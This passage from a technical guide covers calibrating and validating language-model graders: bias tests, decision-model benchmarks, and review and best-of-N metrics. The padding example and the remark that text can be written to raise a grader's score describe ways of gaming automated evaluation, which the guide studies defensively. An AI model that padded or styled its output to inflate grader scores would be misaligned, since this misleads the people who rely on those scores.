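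Perplexity published its models' weights, so a builder can keep a model unchanged for as long as a calibration fit is in use. Subramanian lists pplx-decider 1.2 at 27 billion parameters and a smaller version at 4.5 billion, both under a licence that allows commercial use. When Subramanian sent 50 requests twice, pplx-decider returned the same probabilities both times. JEV's choices also stayed the same, but its probabilities changed by 0.014 on average and by up to 0.07.

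The vendors' speed claims differ in accuracy. Almeida says JEV is "two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient" than existing language models. Li and colleagues found it about 277 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra but only 13 times faster. It was about 9 times cheaper than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI advertises its API as up to 10 times faster than ordinary calls to GPT-6 Luna. Chen and colleagues measured a median time of 140 milliseconds for the API and 1,276 for GPT-6 Luna, which makes the API about 9 times faster. The API was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna but slightly less accurate, answering 68.6% of questions correctly compared with 71.2%.

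### Independent tests of decision models as graders

Subramanian compared 14 decision models with general models on benchmarks for graders. The general models wrote out their probabilities as numbers, so the test doesn't compare the decision models with the general models' token probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) covers several sets of response pairs and measures the calibration of the probability that response A is better than response B, rather than of a yes/no score for a single text.

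| Grader | Accuracy on JudgeBench | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 82.3% | 0.019 |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 0.024 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1% | 0.038 |
| Clef | 76.0% | 0.132 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1% | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 0.087 |

The best decision models were about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning and had lower ECEs. The difference between ECEs of 0.019 and 0.024 is too small to matter, because chance alone could produce an ECE of 0.01 to 0.02 on the main sets, which contain about 2,400 pairs. Clef, Cloudflare's decision model, had the worst ECE in the test, so the decision-model format doesn't guarantee good calibration.

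Reasoning graders were clearly more accurate on these pairs, where the grader has to work out which answer is correct. A reference answer closed most of the gap. For each of 180 problems with a single right answer, Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference, then asked JEV whether each of 16 responses agreed with it. The response with the highest probability of yes was correct 90.8% of the time, at $0.0051 per problem. GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 91.2% at $0.0827, and Opus reached 94.6% at $0.1308. The saving is large because 16 cheap calls share one expensive reference.

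Li and colleagues tested an earlier version of JEV against 16 other graders. The table compares that version with GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote its probabilities. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every answer option, so it can exceed 1.

| Benchmark | JEV accuracy | GPT-6 accuracy | JEV Brier | GPT-6 Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| JudgeBench | 78.6% | 93.1% | 0.297 | 0.095 |
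| HaluEval | 87.3% | 88.4% | 0.196 | 0.213 |

JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, and GPT-6 cost $12.18. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict was evident from the text, but much worse when the grader had to work it out. On JudgeBench, GPT-6's Brier score was less than a third of JEV's. This is consistent with JEV's low ECE in Subramanian's test, because the Brier score also penalises a grader for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

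JEV's small lead on HaluEval comes from incorrect labels. Li and colleagues corrected the labels of 240 answers by hand, and on those answers JEV's Brier score was 0.062, worse than GPT-6's 0.032. Fitting a slope and intercept to faulty labels will calibrate the grader to the errors in them.

### What ordinary open models can do after calibration

Geuter and colleagues asked whether a specialised model is necessary. They read the probabilities of the option letters from four open instruction-tuned models, fitted one temperature for each type of question, and compared the results with JEV's on seven public datasets. The datasets cover general decisions, such as sorting questions by topic, and none tests grading.

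| Model | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 88.0% | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.3% | 0.052 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.4% | 0.077 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87.8% | 0.080 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.8% | 0.094 |

Three of the four models matched JEV's accuracy. Geuter and colleagues write that the models' own probabilities are already better calibrated than JEV's, but only Qwen3.6-27B had a lower ECE. Even that lead is uncertain, because three of the six datasets used to compute the ECE have fewer than 150 items, and chance raises every model's ECE on a small dataset. It is fairer to say that, after temperature scaling, the models' probabilities are about as well calibrated as JEV's.

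The temperature matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues used token probabilities without temperature scaling, Gemma 4 31B was slightly more accurate than JEV but had a much worse Brier score (0.474 compared with 0.349). On 2,352 questions that Geuter and colleagues built, temperature scaling alone raised Gemma's combined score for accuracy and calibration from 72.9 to 79.6, compared with 80.1 for JEV. Much of JEV's advantage over an ordinary open model therefore seems to come from calibration that its developer has already done.

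Geuter and colleagues also trained their own versions of the four models on 261,561 decisions. The trained Gemma 4 31B scored 89.0 on their question set, well above JEV, although they had used the same set to choose some training settings. On the public datasets, training lowered Gemma's ECE to 0.062 but raised Qwen3.6-27B's to 0.064. The software supplied with the trained models moves every yes/no score between 0.2 and 0.8 to either 0.199 or 0.801, so a builder who wants a continuous score has to turn this off.

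### How firm the early results are

Tang and Zheng audited 28 papers on decision models that appeared within nine days of JEV's release, including an early version of *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, only five clearly compared it with token probabilities from an ordinary language model. None of those five found a clear gain in accuracy from the new format. Twelve gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results. Several claims that JEV equalled a larger model came from tests on which nearly every model scored close to 100%.

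The audit's evidence on calibration is mixed. Ibrahim and Zaki found that JEV's probabilities were better calibrated than the written confidence of most general models, but some cheap models surpassed JEV after a single temperature was fitted. In Rafe and Das's study of crash reports, JEV's probabilities implied that 4.8% of labels were positive, while people had marked 2.7%. The fitted slope was 1.63, so JEV was underconfident on this task, and recalibration cut its calibration error on new data by a factor of 3.3.

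Some numbers have already changed. The audit lists JEV as 19.8 points less accurate than GPT-6 on one hard set of response pairs, but the current version of *JEV-as-a-Judge* puts the gap at 13.5 points. The papers by Subramanian and by Geuter and colleagues came out after the audit. Both include larger comparisons and confidence intervals for their main accuracy results, but neither reports intervals for ECE. The model has also changed, from JEV 1.13 in the early papers to 1.14 in Subramanian's. A builder who uses a hosted decision model should record its version with every score and repeat the calibration check on the same labelled texts whenever the version changes.

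## Testing for biases triggered by the graded text

Some biases affect only texts with a certain feature, such as extra length, so unlike a general lean towards yes or no, they can put a worse response above a better one. Suppose someone pads the rice response with two sentences about how convenient frozen rice is. The response still doesn't say how long the rice keeps, but its yes-probability rises from 0.67 to 0.75, enough to pass a threshold of 0.7.

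| Feature | Can it change the score of a single text? | Measured in recent experiments on |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Comparisons, ratings |
| Style and formality | Yes | Comparisons, ratings |
| Cited authority and claims about the source | Yes | Ratings |
| Text by the grader or a related model | Yes | Comparisons, printed yes/no verdicts |
| Language | Yes | Ratings, comparisons |
| Order of the candidates | No | Comparisons |

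The experiments below show which biases are worth testing for. None of them measured the yes-probability of a single text, so anyone building a yes/no grader has to measure the size of each bias in their own grader.

### Why a correlation with length proves little

Longer answers may really be better. *Caesar* (2026), a paper about a system that researches questions on the web, reports a correlation of 0.47 between an answer's length and the score graders gave it. The systems built for deep research wrote longer and better answers than the simpler ones, which was enough to produce the correlation. Among the deep-research systems alone, the correlation was −0.13.

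Human scores for the same texts can help separate length from quality. In *Play Favorites* (2025), graders' ratings rose with length, but the link almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for human scores. But people may like length for its own sake. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a 12.9% preference for longer responses in people and a 17.3% preference in graders. If people score padded text higher, a grader that does so equally will look unbiased when compared with them.

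A matched edit avoids much of this difficulty. The builder changes one feature of a text, keeps the content the same and scores both versions. This compares each text only with its own edited version, so differences in quality between texts can't affect the result.

### A padding test on 200 responses

In a hypothetical test, a builder collects 200 responses, good and bad, and has a language model pad each one without adding any facts. A person checks the edits. The grader then scores all 400 texts with the same prompt, and the mean yes-probability is 0.62 for the originals and 0.71 for the padded versions.

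The mean difference is 0.09. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.09 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.09 \pm 0.028$$

or 0.062 to 0.118. With a standard deviation of 0.30, it would be 0.048 to 0.132. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The calculation has to use the differences within pairs. If the scores within each version have a standard deviation of 0.30, treating the versions as two unrelated groups would give a margin of 0.059, about twice as wide as the paired one, because it would include the variation between responses.

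A mean can hide large changes in a few texts, so the builder should also count how many decisions change. If padding moves 24 of 200 responses above the threshold and 4 below it, the share accepted rises by 10 percentage points. Comparing log-odds also helps, because a bias can barely change a saturated grader's probabilities, which are already close to 0 or 1.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. One is to have the same model reword the text while keeping its original length. If that raises the mean by 0.02, the model's phrasing accounts for that much of the increase and padding for only about 0.07. The other is to have people rate some of the pairs, since padding sometimes makes a text clearer.

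The edited texts should also resemble those the grader will see in use. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a formatting test that puts a bullet in front of one of two identical answers. The measured preference depended on the answer's length.

### Length, formatting and formality

Models probably learn these biases from examples in which thorough answers are also long, formal and neatly formatted. A grader can then give a high score to an answer that has these features but isn't thorough.

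Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models compare matched pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no new facts. Other pairs gave the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullets and bold type. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the padded or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

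| Grader | Padded over original | Markdown over prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be due to chance. The preferences for markdown are too large to be explained by chance. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

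Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five graders chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that rewarded padding could recognise missing content.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, shows the same tendency in unedited answers. When people called a comparison a tie and the grader didn't, the grader chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

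The effects look smaller when a grader rates one text at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) edited answers to 4,500 questions and had seven models rate them from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B gave the unedited answers an average of 5.84. Adding a few explanatory or linking phrases raised the average by 0.16, and adding a few scholarly terms raised it by 0.17. These edits were lighter than Soumik's. Comparisons also magnify a small bias, because a slight preference is enough to decide between two equally good answers.

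### Authority and confidence

A grader may treat a statement about a text as evidence of its quality. Xu and colleagues tested this with citations and added notes, which had these average effects on Llama 3.1 8B's ratings:

| Edit | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| An academic-style citation in the answer | +0.02 |
| "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 |
| "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| A note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 |
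| A note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |
| A statement that the answer had been carefully revised | +0.78 |

Signs of a poor source lowered the rating much more than signs of a good source raised it, and praise from reviewers lowered the rating instead of raising it. The effect of citations averaged near zero but ranged from −0.16 on social reasoning puzzles to +0.21 on questions about medical research. GPT-4.1 was the least affected of the seven models, but the negative edits still lowered its ratings by 0.36 on average.

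The stated source can also affect grades for longer documents. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested two models as reviewers of identical papers. A sentence in the instructions saying that a paper came from a world-leading lab raised its rating by an average of 0.25 points. Removing names, affiliations and earlier reviews before grading takes almost no effort.

Citations may do more harm when the grader has to check facts. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on factual claims, though not in a grading task. Adding a citation, real or invented, consistently raised the models' hallucination rates.

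None of these edits changes only how confident the text sounds, which is hard to do without also changing the content. "Frozen rice keeps for a month" makes a stronger claim than "Frozen rice may keep for a month", and a careful grader might rightly score them differently. A fair test would vary only phrases such as "I think" in claims that are clearly true or clearly false.

### The grader's own text and familiar text

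A model can more easily predict text by a related model, and this familiarity may lead it to grade the text more favorably. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 comparisons in which models from four families judged responses from those same families. Support for a family's responses was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher among graders from that family than among graders from the other three. Graders also gave same-family text about twice the probability per token. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, but this correlation can't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

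The experiment closest to yes/no grading is in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Twelve models printed yes/no verdicts on single responses, using criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a given test. The researchers measured how often each model wrongly passed a failed criterion, then divided the rate for its own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. On coding problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5's ratio is based on rare errors, since 97% of its verdicts were correct.

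Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A grader that can't solve a problem will often judge its own wrong answer to be correct, but it may do the same with another model's wrong answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by using the probabilities of the tokens for each choice to measure how likely a grader was to choose its own wrong answer over a reference response. They then replaced the grader's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

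On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, only 20.0 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. That figure is based on 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, the replacement answers accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Pombal and colleagues also compared how each grader treated its own errors and other models' errors, but they didn't match the errors by question, so differences in difficulty may explain part of their high ratios.

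Telling the grader who wrote a text can by itself bias the score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a task with matched quality, graders raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Self-preference disappeared when the grading was blind.

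### Language

Translation is an almost perfect matched edit. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used professional translations of the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Four models rated them from 1 to 5, and four reward models, which are trained to output a quality score, also scored them. Average ratings differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom.

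The graders could still pick the better of two responses. One reward model chose the better response in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with the same threshold for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Checking only pairwise accuracy would not reveal this difference in acceptance rates.

For the models that gave ratings, the instructions were translated too, so the wording of the prompt may have caused some of the shift. The wording can't explain the reward models' results, because they received no instructions.

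Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspect that graders are more generous when they are less certain, since less predictable text tended to score higher. Awuni and colleagues found instead that, between families of models, more predictable text got more support. Predictability therefore doesn't always shift scores in the same direction, and a test for one bias can't replace a test for the other. Uncertainty also didn't fully explain the difference between languages.

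Evidence from comparisons is mixed on whether graders favour English. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found that translating the material into Chinese or a mix of Chinese and English changed 10.7% to 14.4% of preferences, but that graders showed no systematic preference for English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that when the question was in English, graders usually favoured English answers over ones in another language.

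A separate threshold for each language would correct a consistent shift, but it requires labelled texts in every language and software that identifies the language correctly, which is difficult when a text mixes two languages.

### Presentation order

When a prompt contains two responses, the model processes the second after the first, so it can treat identical responses differently.

In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the graders' choice of winner changed in 55.4% of verdicts when the responses swapped places. Independent random errors alone would reverse at most half of the verdicts, so position must have influenced the graders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found reversals in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

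Other graders show almost no position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the first response's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Soumik found a difference of at most 4 points between the two positions when the responses were identical.

The usual remedy is to average the probabilities from both orders. Soumik instead kept a verdict only if both orders agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. On a benchmark where one response was clearly better, this lowered accuracy for all five graders, by as much as 11 percentage points for GPT-4o.

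Order effects are still possible when a prompt contains only one text. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether the order of the rating options, or of several criteria in one prompt, affects the result. When a prompt contains many texts, their order can also affect the scores. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had the decision model JEV score 16 summaries per call. With one order, its rank correlation with experts was 0.587. Averaging the scores over eight orders raised this to 0.647, the same as scoring each summary separately.

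### PRISM: changing the instruction instead of the text

Unlike a matched edit, PRISM leaves the text unchanged and asks the grader to give a feature, such as length or formality, more weight than usual, then less. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol rated a summary 6 out of 10. It lowered the rating to 5 when asked to give more weight to how much of the article the summary covered, and raised it to 7 when asked to give coverage less weight.

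For each feature *k*, PRISM records two changes. $\Delta_k^+$ is the score with more weight minus the ordinary score $s$, and $\Delta_k^-$ is the ordinary score minus the score with less weight. A regression on human labels then finds the coefficients β for the correction:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s - \sum_k \left(\beta_k^+ \Delta_k^+ + \beta_k^- \Delta_k^-\right)$$

For example, suppose a response's yes-probability is 0.70 ordinarily, 0.80 when length gets more weight, and 0.64 when length gets less. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06. If both coefficients are 0.5, the corrected score is 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.62.

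Yamamoto and Kuroki tested the method on ratings. The table gives rank correlations with human judgements of news summaries and short stories.

| Grader and task | Ordinary score | With PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| JEV, summaries | 0.654 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summaries | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| JEV, stories | 0.459 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stories | 0.462 | 0.546 |

On four other benchmarks, the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The method also required fitting each summary correction to about 1,280 labelled summaries and asking the grader 38 questions instead of one.

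PRISM can improve a score without showing which bias was responsible. On the summaries, eight style features such as length gave a correlation of 0.710, and eight quality features such as accuracy gave 0.705. Because the two sets work about equally well, the coefficient for length doesn't isolate length bias. To measure how much a text's score rises with padding, a builder still has to grade padded texts.

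### What reduces these biases

Averaging over paraphrased prompts doesn't remove these biases, because the same text triggers them under every wording. It also gives little protection against text written to raise the grader's score.

A narrower question leaves less room for irrelevant features to affect the answer. Padding, for example, should hardly matter to "Does the response say how long frozen rice keeps?" *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), in which six graders used a detailed rubric, provides some support for this. Almost all the answers with a deliberately added bias scored lower than the clean versions, and verbosity made little difference. But when Soumik gave graders a rubric with five criteria, agreement with people changed by only −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with criteria that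 a program could check. Narrow questions also take work to write and test, and each one requires an extra call.

A reference answer should help most when the grader would otherwise make the same mistake as the text. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that such shared mistakes cause much of the apparent self-preference. The direct evidence that reference answers reduce bias is weaker, because Subramanian's test of them measured only accuracy. Someone also has to write and check a reference for every question, and open-ended tasks have no single right answer. If a model from the grader's own family writes the reference, it may contain the same errors the grader would make.

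Using a grader from another family addresses self-preference, which averaged 6.7 percentage points in Awuni and colleagues' comparisons. This need not cost more per call, but the unrelated model may be less accurate. It also does little about the preference for markdown, which graders from Google, Anthropic and Meta all showed. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and it required five times as many calls. Changing the make-up of a panel balanced across families altered 18.5% of Awuni and colleagues' pairwise results.

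The cheapest adjustment is to remove the feature. A program can strip markdown from every text before grading, as long as the formatting isn't part of what the grader should judge. It can't remove padding so easily. For length, the builder can add a term to the calibration formula:

$$\text{calibrated log-odds} = a + b\ell + cz$$

Here ℓ is the grader's log-odds and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the text's length exceeds the average. If the fit gives *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = −0.30, a response with a yes-probability of 0.67 that is one standard deviation longer than average gets a fitted probability of 0.60.

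Fitting *c* to human labels keeps the link between length and quality to the extent that the labels support it. In Kishore's simulated data, length correlated at 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with the grader's scores, so removing the link entirely would have penalised good long answers. The method needs a few hundred labels covering both short and long texts of varying quality, and it carries over any preference the raters have for length. Kishore also suggests telling the grader to ignore length, which needs no labels. Rescoring the 200 matched pairs with that instruction would show whether it reduces the 0.09 shift.

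## Deciding what the score can be used for

A calibrated rice grader can still measure the wrong thing, even if padding no longer changes its scores, because calibration only matches the scores to the builder's labels. If the labels come from a thumbs-up button, about 70% of the responses that score 0.7 will get a thumbs-up. But many users will press the button for the rice response without noticing that it leaves out the storage time. The score then predicts whether users will like a response, which isn't the same as whether it answers the question.

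### Validating the score against people

To find out what a score measures, the builder needs people to answer the grader's own question about texts like those it will score:

1. Write down what counts as a yes, including what to do with partial answers.
2. Draw texts at random from those the grader will score in use. If bad responses are rare, add more of them and record how many.
3. Have at least two people label each text without seeing the score or each other's labels.
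4. Compare scores and labels only on texts that played no part in choosing the question, the wordings or the calibration.
5. Have the same people label a neighbouring quality, such as clear writing, and check that the score follows the intended quality more closely.

The fifth step would expose the thumbs-up problem only if the sample includes clear responses that miss part of the question and clumsy responses that answer all of it. If clarity and completeness always occur together, no test can show which one the grader is using.

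A few hundred labels give a rough estimate of a grader's AUROC. With 100 good and 100 bad responses, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the test can't reliably distinguish a grader at 0.80 from one at 0.84.

### When people disagree

Some disagreement comes from an unclear standard. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) reports how people judged the top four products for 100 searches on an Amazon shopping service. 61.1% of the products were relevant if partial matches didn't count, and 93.0% were if they did. Amazon shifted the published percentages to hide its real figures, but the 32-point gap is larger than most grader errors. The rice response is also a partial match. If labellers disagree about it, the builder should decide whether a partial answer counts, rewrite the question and collect the labels again.

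People may still disagree after they have all understood the question. If three of five careful people say yes, recording only the majority answer loses information. The builder can instead use 0.6 as the label, which makes a yes-probability of 0.6 exactly right. The Brier score works with fractional labels without modification.

How often people agree with each other is also a weaker standard for a grader than it seems. If 80% of people would say yes to a text, two people chosen at random agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while a grader that answers yes agrees with a random person 80% of the time. So a grader that agrees with individuals only as often as they agree with each other may be worse than a careful reader. Comparing the grader with the average of several people is a harder test.

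### Accurate graders that disagree about the same people

A 1971 study found that American and British psychiatrists disagreed about patients after watching the same videotaped interviews. Psychiatry later adopted explicit criteria and structured interviews to reduce such disagreement. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) tested whether using language models as raters brings it back.

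Lin used 189 interviews with people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that rates eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more is the usual threshold for further assessment, and 30.2% of the participants reached it. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, transcripts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 graders. Like the rice grader, these graders computed scores from token probabilities, but the options were symptom ratings or totals rather than yes and no.

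Two of the graders had nearly the same AUROC and would make very different decisions about 100 such people, 30 of whom reach the threshold:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 51 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show that Mistral rates everyone too high. Two graders chosen at random from the 540 with an AUROC of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of participants. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between participants for only 10.5%. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

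Of the 40% average disagreement between graders, 38 percentage points came from differences in how many people they flagged. If one grader flags 80 people in 100 and another flags 24, they must disagree about at least 56. But when Lin made each grader flag the same number of people, two graders with good AUROCs still disagreed about 18% of participants.

Resetting each grader's threshold using labels from 40 participants raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between graders to 20%. However, flagging nobody would have been right about 70% of the time. The reset changed how many people each grader flagged but not how it ranked them, so about one participant in five still got a different decision from a different grader.

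Checks that don't use labels were less useful. Most graders gave consistent ratings across the eight symptoms, but this consistency had almost no correlation with AUROC (0.02). Agreement across different instructions correlated with AUROC at 0.71, so low agreement can be a sign of a fragile grader. But choosing the configuration with the highest agreement did no better than using a plain default with digits and the questionnaire's own wording.

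It is also unclear whether the graders measured depression in particular. Only 4% of them matched scores on the depression questionnaire significantly more closely than scores on a post-traumatic stress questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 in this group, which makes them hard to separate. But among people below the depression threshold, those with more trauma symptoms got more flags than their depression scores predicted.

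The 40% figure depends on which graders Lin included. Some instructions changed the standard as well as the wording, and all the models were small compared with current ones and answered without reasoning. Disagreement was 12% among the 75 graders whose AUROC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a grader recognises, and specificity is the share of negative cases. On 86 new interviews, graders with an AUROC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of people.

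A fixed threshold depends on the general level of the scores, but other uses depend on other properties:

| Use | What has to be right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting at a threshold | The level of the scores | Share accepted, and errors of each kind |
| Choosing items to review | Which texts score lowest | Errors caught within the review budget |
| Picking the best of several answers | The order of answers to one prompt | Gain over a random pick |
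| Estimating a success rate | The grader's error rates | Corrected rate and its interval |
| Training a model | The scores of texts that training produces | Agreement with people or another grader during training |

### Choosing items to review

A team that can check only 5% of a system's answers will want to check the ones most likely to be wrong. Gulati and Wunder tested how well the yes-probability identifies wrong solutions among their three models' answers to maths problems. They compared it with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the moment of the verdict to predict whether the solution is correct. The probe needed training on about 7,000 labelled solutions for each combination of model and problem set.

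With Gemma 3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, about 80 of 1,319 answers were wrong. The yes-probability and the probe had similar AUROCs, 0.848 and 0.879, but the 66 answers the probe scored lowest included 39 of the errors (48.7%), compared with 21 (26.3%) for the yes-probability. A random 66 would have included about four.

AUROC hides this difference because it covers every possible budget. Let π be the share of answers that are wrong. Gulati and Wunder prove that

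$$\text{average share of errors caught} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

where the average runs over all review budgets from 0% to 100%. For the yes-probability here, π is 0.061 and the average is 0.83. A team that reviews 5% of answers gets no benefit from good performance at 60%. On the same problems, Qwen2.5's yes-probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 compared with 0.858), and still caught fewer errors at 5% (30.8% compared with 40.2%).

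When the team could review 5% of answers, the probe caught more errors in all six combinations of model and problem set, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. For Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K, the advantage was no longer distinguishable from chance when the team could review 20%.

When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one problem set and tested it on the other, its AUROC was lower than the yes-probability's in five of six cases. For Llama 3.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe scored 0.595 and the yes-probability 0.696. The weights' numerical precision and the limit on reply length also changed between the two sets, so the cause is uncertain. A builder without labels for the current task should use the yes-probability, and one with thousands of labels and access to the model's activations should try a probe.

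The score doesn't need to be calibrated to choose which answers to review, because only the order of the scores matters. But the team should also check a random sample of the answers it would otherwise release. In the Gemma example, when the yes-probability was used to select answers for review, about 4.7% of the unreviewed answers were wrong. Labels on the flagged answers alone would not have revealed this.

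A system can use more computation on flagged answers instead of sending them to a person, but a second attempt won't always fix an answer that is probably wrong. When Llama solved every GSM8K problem five more times and took the majority answer, it corrected 120 errors but made 28 correct answers wrong.

### Picking the best of several answers

Many systems generate several answers to a prompt and show the user the one with the highest score. A high correlation across a whole dataset can be misleading for this use. The invented scores below have a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, yet the grader gives the worse answer a higher score on both prompts.

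| Prompt | Answer | People's rating | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | First | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Easy | Second | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | First | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hard | Second | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The correlation is high because the grader gives lower scores to answers to the hard prompt, which are worse. Scoring this way doesn't help with choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this problem on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The scores were ratings from 0 to 100 that GPT-5 printed, not yes-probabilities. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

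A more useful measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the grader achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{grader's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best response} - \text{random pick}}$$

Recovery is the gain in average quality over all prompts from using the grader's picks instead of random ones, divided by the gain from always picking the best response. If random picks average 0.74, the best responses average 0.90 and the grader's picks average 0.78, recovery is 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the grader had become no better at separating the good responses. The test set should therefore contain close alternatives like those the system will produce.

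Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs from the same prompt. When it compared the responses directly, it chose the one with the higher reference score in 78.5% of the tied pairs whose reference scores differed. A yes-probability would also break most ties, but how often it would break them correctly needs testing. However, in a small test with 40 prompts and all six pairs of four responses, GPT-5's recovery was lower with direct comparisons (68.6%) than with separate ratings (79.8%).

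Stronger graders did much better. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and a recovery of 69.4%. All five models in that test had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. Recalibrating their scores with a rising curve improved the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged, because the curve kept the responses in the same order.

Landesberg also compared two ways of getting a probability that response A is better than response B, using 490 pairs. The average calibration error was 0.12 when the grader wrote the probability as a number and 0.27 when it came from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". In the group with the highest token probabilities, the average was 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. The gap may differ for a yes/no question, and it should shrink after calibration because these probabilities had no fitted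 temperature. These errors measure calibration rather than ranking, and yes-probabilities ranked the household agents' steps better than written numbers did.

### Estimating how often a system succeeds

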